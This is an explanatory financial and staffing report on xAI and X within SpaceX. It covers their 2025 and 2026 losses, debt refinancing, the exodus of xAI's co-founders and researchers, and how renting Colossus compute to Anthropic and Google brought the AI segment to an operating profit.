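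The subscriber numbers fit this estimate. At the end of 2025, about 4.1 million people paid for X's subscriptions and 0.9 million paid for Grok's. Grok's subscriber count had more than doubled to 1.9 million by the end of March 2026, although by then it included a new plan called SuperGrok Lite.

### A calendar year, not the time since a merger

The $6.4 billion loss covers January to December 2025. It is often described as what xAI and X lost "since they merged", but xAI took over X on 28 March 2025, so the figure includes nearly three months before the merger. SpaceX did not buy xAI until February 2026.

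The quarterly figures can be used to estimate the merged business's loss. The segment had an operating loss of $936 million in the first quarter of 2025, almost all of it before the merger. The segment then lost $5,419 million in the remaining nine months of the year and $2,469 million in the first quarter of 2026. xAI and X therefore lost about $7.9 billion in their first year together, which is more than the common description suggests.

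The error is easy to make because the accounts combine the three companies for every period they cover, as SpaceX explains in its note on the mergers. If the business SpaceX bought had been unrelated to it, SpaceX's 2025 accounts would have contained none of the AI loss.

SpaceX's accounts therefore include X's results from the start of 2023, more than two years before X joined xAI, and xAI's results from March 2023, when it began operations. For the same reason, they include a write-down of the Twitter name from two and a half years before SpaceX owned the network.

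The accounts leave out sales between the three companies, so the revenue is lower than the sum of what xAI and X would have reported separately. Leaving out these sales doesn't change the operating loss, because each sale was also a cost to the company that paid.

### From the operating loss to the cash

SpaceX also publishes a more favorable measure, Segment Adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), which also excludes share-based pay, restructuring and impairment. The table starts from the operating loss, adds these items back and then subtracts capital expenditure. Negative numbers are losses or cash the business needed.

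| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating result | −3,973 | −1,561 | −6,355 | −2,469 |
| Add depreciation and amortization | 1,180 | 1,679 | 3,568 | 1,493 |
| Add pay in shares | 3 | 16 | 1,063 | 378 |
| Add restructuring | 237 | 213 | 487 | −11 |
| Add impairment | 3,775 | – | – | – |
| **Segment Adjusted EBITDA** | **1,222** | **347** | **−1,237** | **−609** |
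| Subtract capital expenditure | 463 | 5,633 | 12,727 | 7,723 |
| **Approximate cash result** | **759** | **−5,286** | **−13,964** | **−8,332** |

A loss of $1.2 billion, a loss of $6.4 billion and a cash need of $14.0 billion can therefore all describe the same year, and each is useful for a different purpose.

The $1.2 billion shows whether incoming money covers daily bills such as salaries, electricity and rented computers. It is a poor guide to profitability because it leaves out the cost of the machines, which is very large for a company that trains AI models on its own processors. In 2025 the segment's depreciation and amortization alone exceeded its revenue.

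The $6.4 billion operating loss is the best single measure of how far the business was from covering its costs, because it includes a year's depreciation on its equipment. That depreciation depends on an estimate of how long the equipment will remain useful. SpaceX's servers and networking equipment had cost $22.7 billion by the end of 2025, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. Depreciating $22.7 billion over six years would add $3.8 billion a year to expenses, compared with $5.7 billion over four years. If new chips make the old ones obsolete sooner than SpaceX assumes, its reported losses have been too small.

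The $14.0 billion is roughly the cash funding the segment needed during the year. It overstates the cost of operating in 2025, because most of the machines will still be working in 2029. Morningstar gives the same figure as the segment's free cash flow loss, meaning the cash it used, including capital expenditure.

Even the $14.0 billion leaves out interest, the cash settlements with Twitter's former employees, and equipment that had arrived but that SpaceX had not yet paid for. Across the whole company, those unpaid purchases totaled $7.1 billion at the end of 2025, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. SpaceX does not divide them by segment, but much of the total was probably for AI, which accounted for 61% of the company's capital expenditure in 2025.

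### The earlier leaks

The leaked documents that Dataconomy cited before the merger put xAI's revenue at $107 million in the third quarter of 2025 and its cash use at $7.8 billion over nine months. These figures are much smaller than the $3.2 billion of revenue in the prospectus and the $14.0 billion cash need it implies, but the two sets are compatible.

Most of the gap in revenue comes from X. The leaked quarterly revenue of $107 million would come to $428 million over a year, close to the most that Grok could have earned according to the audited accounts. The leaked figure may also include sales to Musk's other companies, and SpaceX has since cancelled out some of those sales in its accounts. Bloomberg Government called the combined revenue of xAI and X scant compared with SpaceX's. The accounts later showed that this combined revenue was about a fifth of what rockets and Starlink brought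 in.

Part of the gap in cash arises because the leaked figure covers nine months rather than a year. At the same rate, xAI would have used $10.4 billion in twelve months. The remaining $3.6 billion could reflect faster spending at the end of the year. The segment's capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026 was three times that of a year earlier, so it probably rose sharply in late 2025. The leaked figure may also have used a different definition of cash spending, so the two figures can only match approximately.

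### What interest adds

SpaceX does not report interest for each segment, but its list of debts allows a good estimate. X and xAI owed almost all of SpaceX's $22.0 billion of debt at the end of 2025, and SpaceX had borrowed nothing on its own credit line.

| Debt at the end of 2025 | $ million | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| X's loans | 12,470 | 9.8% and 12.4% |
| xAI's loans and notes | 4,990 | about 12% |
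| Sale and leaseback of AI equipment | 4,507 | not given separately |
| Everything else | 82 | various |

In November 2025, an xAI subsidiary sold data-center equipment to a related party and rented it back. Accounting rules treat this particular sale and leaseback as a loan, so the $4.5 billion appears in the accounts as debt.

SpaceX's interest expense for 2025 was $1,945 million. It consists of $1,797 million on debt and $317 million on certain leases, minus $169 million that the company added to the cost of data centers and other projects under construction. Adding this interest to the $6.4 billion operating loss gives an AI loss of $8.0 billion to $8.3 billion, depending on whether those leases belong to the AI segment.

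Most of this interest comes from financing Musk's takeover of Twitter, not from Grok. SpaceX's interest expense was already $1,693 million in 2023 and $1,580 million in 2024, when nearly all of its debt consisted of loans X had taken on at the time of the purchase and xAI had not yet borrowed any significant amount.

In March 2026 SpaceX replaced the expensive loans with a $20 billion bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing until a company arranges longer-term funding. Its interest rate was 4.58% at the end of that month. The lower rate saves roughly $1.2 billion a year on the $17.5 billion of X and xAI debt that the loan replaced. SpaceX paid $1,164 million in penalties for early repayment, about as much as it will save in the first year. It recorded a total loss of $1,526 million on the repayment, which is also outside the AI segment's operating loss.

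The lower rate is one of the clearest benefits xAI got from the merger, since banks were now lending to a company with Starlink's profits behind it. But SpaceX briefly broke the terms of its own credit line by taking over xAI's debts, and it needed a waiver from the banks a month later.

### Who paid for it

Starlink's segment made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, which offset much of the AI loss in SpaceX's total. The cash figures, however, do not support the claim that Starlink paid for Grok.

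Starlink's segment earned $7.2 billion in Segment Adjusted EBITDA and spent $4.2 billion on satellites and other equipment, leaving about $3.0 billion. The Space segment used $3.2 billion on the same measure, mostly because of Starship, the large rocket it is developing, so Starlink's surplus roughly covered the rockets. SpaceX did put $2 billion into xAI's preferred shares, which have priority over ordinary shares, and this is the clearest case of money moving from the older business to the AI business before the merger.

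xAI sold $17.9 billion of preferred shares to investors other than SpaceX in 2025. The AI business also borrowed $16.1 billion, but used about $6.9 billion of it to repay older debts, mostly X's. After those repayments, the share sales and loans brought in about $27 billion, compared with a cash need of $14.0 billion and about $1.5 billion of interest payments.

The AI business raised over $11 billion more than it used, which helps explain why SpaceX's cash rose from $11.4 billion to $24.7 billion in its combined accounts during a year of heavy losses. xAI raised money easily in 2025, though lenders seem to have seen considerable risk, judging by the interest rates on its debt.

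The accounts also show that xAI had received about $13.5 billion of its $20 billion funding round by the end of December, before the round was completed in January 2026. That left about $6.5 billion to arrive in the new year, less than the segment's capital expenditure in the first quarter alone.

SpaceX's new shareholders ultimately bear the cost of the old debts. SpaceX must repay the bridge loan from the proceeds of its share sale within six months of receiving them, so some of the $75 billion that investors paid in June 2026 was due to go to the banks that had refinanced Musk's purchase of Twitter.

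### The first quarter of 2026

The loss was still growing when SpaceX published its prospectus. In the first three months of 2026, the AI segment had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.469 billion, more than two and a half times the loss in the same quarter of 2025. At that rate, the loss for a full year would be about $9.9 billion.

Research and development again accounted for most of the change, rising from $908 million to $2,379 million. GPU depreciation made up $908 million of the increase, coincidentally as much as the entire research budget a year before. xAI's costs now included a full quarter of expenses for the data centers it had built in 2025.

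Revenue grew by only 12.5%. Subscriptions to X and Grok brought in $177 million more than a year earlier, but advertising revenue fell by $100 million. SpaceX attributes the fall to rebuilding X's advertising system, which briefly disrupted sales.

Capital expenditure tripled to $7.723 billion, and the quarter's cash need was about $8.3 billion. The rest of SpaceX could not have covered this, since rockets and Starlink together used about $0.6 billion in cash after their own capital expenditure. SpaceX's debt rose by $7.1 billion in the quarter, and the company also sold new shares.

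SpaceX's cash and short-term securities together fell by only $1.1 billion in the quarter. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* noted that cash alone fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion, but SpaceX had moved some of its cash into securities, of which it held $7.8 billion at the end of March. The rise in debt was more worrying, because SpaceX kept its reserves nearly level by borrowing.

SpaceX warned investors to expect "a multi-year investment horizon" before the AI segment's new data centers produced lasting positive Segment Adjusted EBITDA. The first-quarter figures include no rent from Anthropic, which signed its agreements with SpaceX in May.

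### The loss beside those of other AI developers

Large losses are common among companies that train AI models. Dividing operating costs by revenue makes it easier to compare companies of different sizes. The AI segment's operating costs were $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2024, $2.99 in 2025 and $4.02 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $1 for a business that breaks even.

Anthropic, by contrast, reportedly expected its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10.9 billion, up 130%, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year*. That quarterly revenue would be more than three times what the AI segment took in during all of 2025, when the segment's revenue grew by 22%.

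The comparison is rough because SpaceX's figures are reported results, while Anthropic's are a forecast for a later period. Anthropic also had an advantage in that quarter because, according to the SpaceX prospectus, Anthropic would pay a reduced fee for the Memphis data centers in May and June. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, a quarter's rent would be $3.75 billion, about a third of the revenue Anthropic expected.

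In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both still considering share sales, so early comparisons with SpaceX's AI business had to rely on leaks and forecasts, which can be based on different definitions of a loss. For example, one company may include pay in shares and another may leave it out. That choice would have changed the AI segment's 2025 loss by $1.1 billion.

The largest problem with comparing the AI segment to Anthropic or OpenAI is that it includes X, and neither of them owns a social network of that size. X's advertising brought in $1.8 billion in 2025 and needed much less computing than Grok, so including it makes the segment look more efficient than a company that sold only Grok would be. If Grok earned about $400 million, the segment spent nearly $13 on research and development for each dollar of Grok revenue, before the cost of serving its users. X also added the $1.3 billion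 of restructuring and amortization, which makes the segment look worse, but that is less than X's advertising revenue, and none of it is a cost of developing Grok.

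## Who left xAI, and why?

Eight of the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk left the company in the first quarter of 2026. By May, more than 50 other researchers and engineers had also left. Some resigned and others lost their jobs, but it isn't clear how many were in each group.

Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from Musk's remarks, a few farewell posts and interviews with former employees who asked not to be named. It is strongest for frustration with xAI's direction and much weaker for workload and money.

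### The co-founders

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of xAI's twelve-person founding team, which included Musk, had left by 11 February. Tony Wu announced his exit on 9 February and Jimmy Ba on 10 February, a week after SpaceX bought the company. At least six other researchers had left in the preceding weeks.

| Co-founder | Role or background | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024, for OpenAI |
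| Christian Szegedy | Former Google engineer | First half of 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | Researcher, formerly at Google | August 2025, to start an investment firm |
| Greg Yang | Formerly at Microsoft | January 2026, for health reasons |
| Tony Wu | Reasoning | 9 February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | Research and safety | 10 February 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | Macrohard, the AI agent project | By mid-March 2026 |
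| Zihang Dai | Researcher | By mid-March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | Image generation | 12 March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Pre-training | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Operations, close aide to Musk | 27 March 2026 |

Szegedy's departure date is uncertain. Nolan puts it in February 2025, while Wayt, in *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, puts it in May.

On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around". Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, had also left. Four days later, only two co-founders remained, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026). xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to build an agent that could do any office job, because Pohlen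 had left only weeks after taking charge of it.

Kroiss and Nordeen were the last two co-founders to leave. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) dates Nordeen's exit to Friday 27 March. Seven of the eleven left within eight weeks of the SpaceX purchase.

### More than 50 others

In May, The Information published its count of researchers and engineers who worked on the Grok models and left after SpaceX bought xAI in February. It described the departures as an "exodus" in its headline. The count came from several people with knowledge of the moves and doesn't include the co-founders. It combines layoffs, firings and resignations, so people who repeat it as the number who "quit" are overstating the resignations.

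Staff left the teams for coding, world models (AI systems that learn to simulate physical surroundings) and Grok's voice features, and the pre-training team under Juntang Zhuang. At least 11 people went to Meta and at least seven to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Together they make up about a third of the departures. A new job at Meta doesn't prove that someone resigned from xAI, since Meta could also hire people xAI had dismissed.

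It is hard to judge how large a loss 50 people is, because the available figures for xAI's technical staff are poor. The jobs-data site TrueUp lists 1,900 people at xAI, so 50 would be about 2.6% of the workforce. But that total includes lawyers, operations staff and others who don't build models. Software engineering made up 67 of the 225 jobs xAI was advertising, or 30%. If the existing staff had the same mix, xAI had about 570 engineers and lost 9% of them in just over three months. At that pace it would lose around 30% in a year.

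This estimate is rough because a company's vacancies can differ a lot from its current staff. The group that worked directly on Grok's models may also have been well under 570 people, which would make the share higher. But the count may overstate the net loss, because it leaves out new hires. xAI had been hiring quickly the year before, when at least 19 researchers and engineers joined from Google alone by mid-August, according to Wayt.

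### Musk's explanation

Musk presented the exits as largely his own decision. In February he said a reorganization had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". At an all-hands meeting that month, he said some employees are better suited to the early stage of a company than to later ones, according to a New York Times report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The reorganization divided xAI into four groups: the main Grok model and voice; coding; images and video; and Macrohard.

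The Information reported that the departures included layoffs and firings, which partly supports Musk's explanation. But he didn't say which people he had pushed out, and his explanation fits some of the exits badly. Musk put Pohlen in charge of a major project a few weeks before Pohlen left, which a manager doesn't usually do with someone he plans to remove. Pohlen may have disappointed Musk very quickly or decided to go, but his exit doesn't look like a planned change.

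Musk was more open about xAI's problems in the March post, but he didn't say who had built the company wrongly. He compared the rebuilding with an earlier one at Tesla. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, lists him as xAI's chief executive from March 2023 until SpaceX bought it, so he was in charge when it was first built.

He also began looking for replacements among people xAI had turned away. He wrote that many talented applicants had not received an offer or even an interview, added "My apologies", and said that he and a colleague were going back through the old applications. This is a sensible, inexpensive way to find people, but it suggests that xAI had been choosing badly. SpaceX still promoted its selectiveness to investors, saying it had accepted under 2% of its engineering applicants in 2025, though such a rate depends heavily on how many people apply.

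### What former employees said

In the most detailed account, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, Field (2026) interviewed two former employees for The Verge. Both complained that xAI was copying its competitors. One said it was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had never moved clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic, even though it worked very fast. The other said xAI took almost no risks and avoided anything another company hadn't already tried.

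They also objected to how Musk ran the company. One said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." The other said that leaders disagreed about which features to build, that infighting sometimes stalled work, and that many release decisions happened in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

Safety was another grievance. One of Field's sources said that many of his colleagues were disillusioned by the focus on sexual content and the disregard for safety, and that xAI had let its safety team go. The organization chart Musk published in February showed no safety team, and Ba, who had led safety work, left the same week. This makes the complaint credible, but the evidence that safety drove people out is weaker because it rests on one person's impression of his colleagues.

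Both people had left before Field published these interviews on 13 February, one of them before the reorganization. They can describe the conditions that later leavers had worked under, but they couldn't know why somebody resigned in April.

The public farewells were milder. Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team". Vahid Kazemi, another former employee, wrote that all AI labs were "building the exact same thing, and it's boring", and that he was starting something new. A group of former employees founded an AI infrastructure company called Nuraline.

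xAI's leadership had been unsettled for some time before the purchase. Within a year it had lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering, and Linda Yaccarino had resigned as head of X without a successor. Researchers who stayed through all this were then working for a rocket company whose owner wanted to put data centers in orbit. Some may have found that exciting. Others had joined a small AI lab and no longer worked at one.

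### Workload, rival offers and shares

Nolan reports tensions inside xAI over the pace of product development and Musk's technical demands. Musk was also frustrated that Grok's animated chat characters, called "companions", were used less than he expected. SpaceX describes its own culture as "intense". Hard deadlines could well have worn people down, but they don't explain why so many left in February and March, unless the pressure had increased shortly before.

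xAI staff could find well-paid work at rival companies. In January, Fortune (2026) described large cash packages from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and particularly Meta. Google and Meta also gave AI researchers shares they could turn into cash quickly, sometimes within months. A young company like xAI had trouble matching that because its shares were riskier and harder to sell.

xAI's competitors were also losing people to rival offers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in July. Thinking Machines, which had hired at least seven people from xAI, lost its fourth co-founder within a year when Lilian Weng rejoined OpenAI. Any AI lab should therefore expect some of the losses xAI had in 2026, but losing all eleven co-founders in about two years is extreme, and general demand for researchers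 can't explain it alone.

The merger with SpaceX also made leaving easier, because eligible xAI workers could take $75.46 in cash for each share instead of SpaceX stock. Field suggests this gave employees more money to pursue their own ideas. The AI segment had granted $1.1 billion in share-based pay in 2025.

Someone who kept their xAI shares instead of taking cash in February was 53% better off at the close of SpaceX's first day of public trading, 12 June. After SpaceX's five-for-one split, one xAI share became 0.7165 SpaceX shares, worth about $115 at that day's closing price of $161. People who left before 12 June could have taken the cash in February, but they couldn't have sold SpaceX shares on the stock market when they left.

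The timing fits this explanation, since seven co-founders left within eight weeks of the merger. It fits Musk's reorganization equally well, because he announced that in the same month. Four other co-founders had left before the merger. Money probably affected when some people left more than whether they wanted to leave, though no employee has given it as the main reason in a published account.

### What leaves with a pre-training team

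Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Even a few of the people who do this work are hard to replace, because a developer can't afford to repeat a full-size training run until it works.

The team first trains many small models with different data mixtures, designs and settings, and measures how their errors fall as the models grow. It uses those results to predict what will work at full size, then commits tens of thousands of processors to one run for weeks or months. When the error rate suddenly jumps or part of the cluster fails, somebody has to decide whether to wait, change a setting or go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

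A wrong decision is expensive. If a training run uses 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each, it costs $4.8 million a day. Two wasted weeks cost $67 million, more than most companies would spend on a research team in a year.

When researchers leave, the company keeps the code, the data, the finished models and the records of past runs. Most of what it loses is the reasons behind them. A researcher may remember that a data filter removed too much good text, that a promising design failed once the model became large, or that one alarming pattern in the error rate usually goes away by itself. People write down successful methods more often than failed ones. A new team can rediscover this knowledge, but it has to repeat the failed experiments to do so.

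Hiring experienced people replaces much of the general skill lost when staff leave. xAI built its first team this way, and Wayt counted at least 40 former Google employees who had joined since 2023. A researcher from another lab already knows how to plan a large training run but still has to learn xAI's software and machines, which is much faster if some of the old team are there to explain them. That is why the sequence of exits was so damaging. Kroiss, who had led pre-training, left in March, and more of the team had gone by May.

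Unlike hiring individuals, buying a company brings in people who already work well together, but it helps only in the areas they know. Cursor's strength was turning models into coding tools, so its staff could improve how Grok wrote code but could not replace everyone who had built Grok's underlying model.

Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came out in July and August, so the departures didn't stop xAI from releasing models. But pre-training happens well before a release, so some of the people who left in spring may have worked on the models SpaceX launched in summer. A model the new team has trained from the start would be a better test of how the departures affected xAI's ability to build models.

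### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX's prospectus contained very little about the departures or the rebuilding of xAI. The closest reference, quoted by Bloomberg Government, was to "changes in personnel" in a list of steps to integrate the AI business. On 16 June, four days after the shares began trading, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX had mentioned neither the co-founders' exits nor Musk's post about rebuilding xAI. SOC advises pension funds with ties to trade unions and owns no SpaceX shares. It had already warned investors about SpaceX's governance.

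SOC also argued that the exits should have led SpaceX to consider testing xAI's assets for impairment. This part of its case is weaker, because the AI segment's goodwill probably comes mainly from Musk's purchase of Twitter. The value of that goodwill depends more on X's advertisers and users than on who trains Grok.

The complaint about disclosure is more convincing. In the same filing, SpaceX called its ability to attract and retain technical talent "a significant competitive advantage" and cited an average tenure of 12 years across its leadership team. xAI was three years old and had just lost every founder but one. The press had reported the exits, but an investor who relied on the prospectus would have had a much better impression of xAI's staffing than the facts supported.

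### Hires and cuts since June

The largest group of new staff joined when SpaceX bought Cursor. xAI had already hired two Cursor employees, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, in March, and the companies began working together on model training in April. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete. SpaceX paid about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November.

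Musk spoke to the new staff by video on the day SpaceX announced that the deal had closed, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. He contrasted xAI's position with that of Tesla and SpaceX, which he called "dominant", and made clear that he wanted Cursor's people to help him catch up, as Pearl recounts. Cursor said it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. SpaceX had more computers than its remaining researchers could put to good use, while Cursor had the staff but was short of computing power.

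Around September, Musk also replaced several leaders of the team that builds the data centers. The new managers came from SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*, which links the change to civil engineering concerns. SpaceX could fill these jobs internally because it had many people who could run large construction projects, but it had no similar reserve of language-model researchers.

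In the biggest known cut, in November, SpaceX laid off around 60 people within about a week. They had worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and videos, and were most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The number laid off was above the low end of the May count. Zhang, who had overseen image generation, and his close colleague Liu had left eight months earlier. The restructuring charge for 2025 came from Twitter and includes none of these job losses.

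Musk's relations with the engineers who remained also seem to have been strained. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), he changed the chat's name to "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". He may have meant it as a joke or a challenge, but he was still taunting his engineers about a rental business he had approved.

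## How did the AI business reach an operating profit by autumn 2026?

The AI segment reached an operating profit by renting out its computers, mostly to Anthropic. It lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before the large rental contracts began, and made $431 million in the third. Anthropic appears to have supplied about two thirds of the segment's revenue that quarter. The profit equaled roughly eight days of Anthropic's payments. Either company can end the arrangement in 2027.

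### What Anthropic rents

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May 2026 without giving a price. Anthropic would take all the capacity of the first Colossus site, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs. The agreements soon covered part of Colossus II as well, bringing the total to about 325,000 GPUs, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online.

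Anthropic's payments to SpaceX add up to nearly $45 billion over three years, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported on the day SpaceX published its prospectus. The rent of $15 billion a year is almost five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. Each GPU costs Anthropic about $3,850 a month, or $5.27 an hour, including storage and networking.

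Anthropic uses the machines mainly for inference (running finished models for customers), according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. It needed the capacity urgently and raised the usage limits for its coding tool and for developers as soon as it had access, citing the SpaceX deal.

The three-year total was not guaranteed. In the first version of the prospectus, which Willison quotes, SpaceX wrote that either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum term. Read literally, those terms assured SpaceX of only three months of rent at any time, or $3.75 billion at the full rate.

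### Musk's 180-day lease

Musk described the agreement differently in several posts on 27 and 28 May. "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years," he wrote, though he thought it might. He said the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, and that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". Rajan pointed out in the Reuters article *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* that SpaceX had not mentioned a six-month lease in its prospectus.

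Investors had good reason to care about the length of the lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* compared $45 billion over 36 months with at most $7.5 billion over six. The six-month figure is slightly too high because Anthropic paid a reduced rate for the first two months.

The 180-day minimum made the contract firmer than SpaceX had disclosed, because the first prospectus implied only 90 days. Campbell makes a similar point in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, writing that SpaceX was guaranteed 180 days of revenue and should have included this in the prospectus from the start. Many readers instead thought Musk was weakening a contract that his own company had just advertised, and he did contradict the headlines about a three-year deal.

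SpaceX amended its prospectus on Monday 1 June to say that either side could give 90 days' notice only "after the initial three-month period", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk had the total right. But his wording was inaccurate, because a 180-day lease followed by 90 days' notice would last at least 270 days.

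In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that SpaceX had kept the three-month period in its final prospectus of 12 June. It also describes an exchange in which the SEC's staff asked SpaceX on 29 May whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves. A company usually needn't file contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but it must file one on which its business is "substantially dependent".

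SpaceX replied on 1 June that it did not depend on Anthropic in this way. It said that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to its own models. It also argued that a contract either side could leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with substantial dependence, and said it had negotiated for the exit because it wanted flexibility. This supports Musk's claim that SpaceX asked for the short term, although the account comes from his own company and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

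### What happened when the 180 days ended

The 180 days ended on 2 November, counting from Anthropic's announcement. Neither company left; they had already agreed to a much larger deal with a later exit.

The contract's maximum value had reached $84.5 billion by the end of September, when Reuters saw a filing that Anthropic had prepared for its own share sale, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). By 26 October it was $120.5 billion. The table compares the June and October terms, using the dates that Cape Fear Advisors worked out from the filings. There are two dates for October because the companies' two agreements have different minimum terms.

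| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | about $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Either side may first give notice | August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest possible exit | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, when the full fee begins. At that rate, Anthropic would pay $37.2 billion a year, almost 12 times the AI segment's revenue in 2025.

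Only a small part of the $120.5 billion is committed, and the rest depends on both companies choosing to continue. If Anthropic's monthly payments stay at their third-quarter average until December and it then leaves as early as possible, it will pay at least about $16 billion from October onwards. The minimum is closer to $25 billion if SpaceX reaches full capacity early and nearly all of that capacity falls under the agreement with the later exit.

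### Google and Reflection AI

In May, Musk also said that SpaceX was talking to other companies about selling them compute on a large scale. Google became the second big customer, paying about $920 million a month. The full fee applies from October 2026, according to INDmoney's *How SpaceX's AI Problem Became A $26B Google and Anthropic Deal*, and the contract runs until June 2029, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX would receive about $30 billion over those 33 months.

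SpaceX had to deliver Google's capacity by 30 September. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that if SpaceX was more than a month late, Google could terminate the contract or accept fewer chips at a lower fee. The contract was still in force in late November, when Musk said Google wanted more compute. In *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, Kowalski (2026) reported this remark along with the clause that lets Google leave on 90 days' notice from 2027.

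Google runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and develops its own AI chips, so its decision to rent from SpaceX suggests a shortage in 2026. SpaceX also has a contract with Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models, and it includes a similar exit clause. Cursor was an outside customer from April, but SpaceX has owned it since August and no longer counts its payments as revenue.

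The early-exit terms also seem to explain why SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the rental agreements it signed in the second quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Anthropic and Google contracts were worth about $75 billion over their full terms, but SpaceX probably counted only the rent that customers could not cancel. Six months of rent from Anthropic is at most $7.5 billion, and six months from Google, October to March, is $5.5 billion. If Google had signed by the end of June, those two minimum terms account for up to $13.0 billion of the $14.1 billion.

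### The second and third quarters

The next table shows how the AI segment's results changed during 2026, in billions of dollars. SpaceX renamed the segment "Super Intelligence" in its third-quarter report. Operating costs are revenue minus the operating result.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating costs | 3.29 | 3.82 | 7.13 |
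| **Operating result** | **−2.47** | **−1.26** | **0.43** |
| Capital expenditure | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

The segment therefore spent $4.02 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter, $1.49 in the second and $0.94 in the third.

Rent accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the second quarter. Revenue rose $1.74 billion from the first quarter, with $1.6 billion of the increase coming from the new rental agreements. Revenue from everything else, including Grok and advertising on X, grew by only about $0.14 billion. Segment Adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, turned positive at $1.15 billion.

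SpaceX's shares initially fell 11% after its second-quarter report, its first as a public company, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The article also reported that one buyer, identified only as "Customer B", supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue. Starlink and the AI segment together took in $6.9 billion that quarter, so Customer B paid at least $1.3 billion.

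SpaceX reported $7.56 billion of AI revenue for the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier and well above the $6.47 billion analysts had expected. The AI business made an operating profit of $431 million, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its costs rose by $4.6 billion from a year earlier, mainly because SpaceX was building more data centers, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

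The AI segment had overtaken Starlink's in revenue but not in profit. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first since going public. Starlink's segment earned $2.37 billion of that, more than five times as much as AI.

### How much came from rent, and how much from Grok and X?

SpaceX divides the segment's third-quarter revenue into $538 million of advertising and $7,022 million of "solutions and infrastructure", which includes rent, subscriptions to Grok and X, data licenses and Cursor. It does not publish a separate figure for that quarter's rent.

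SpaceX attributes 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $14.575 billion, or $5.03 billion, to Customer B. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. The amount is consistent with that report because it averages $1.68 billion a month, which is between the $1.25 billion a month in the June contract and the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic will pay from December.

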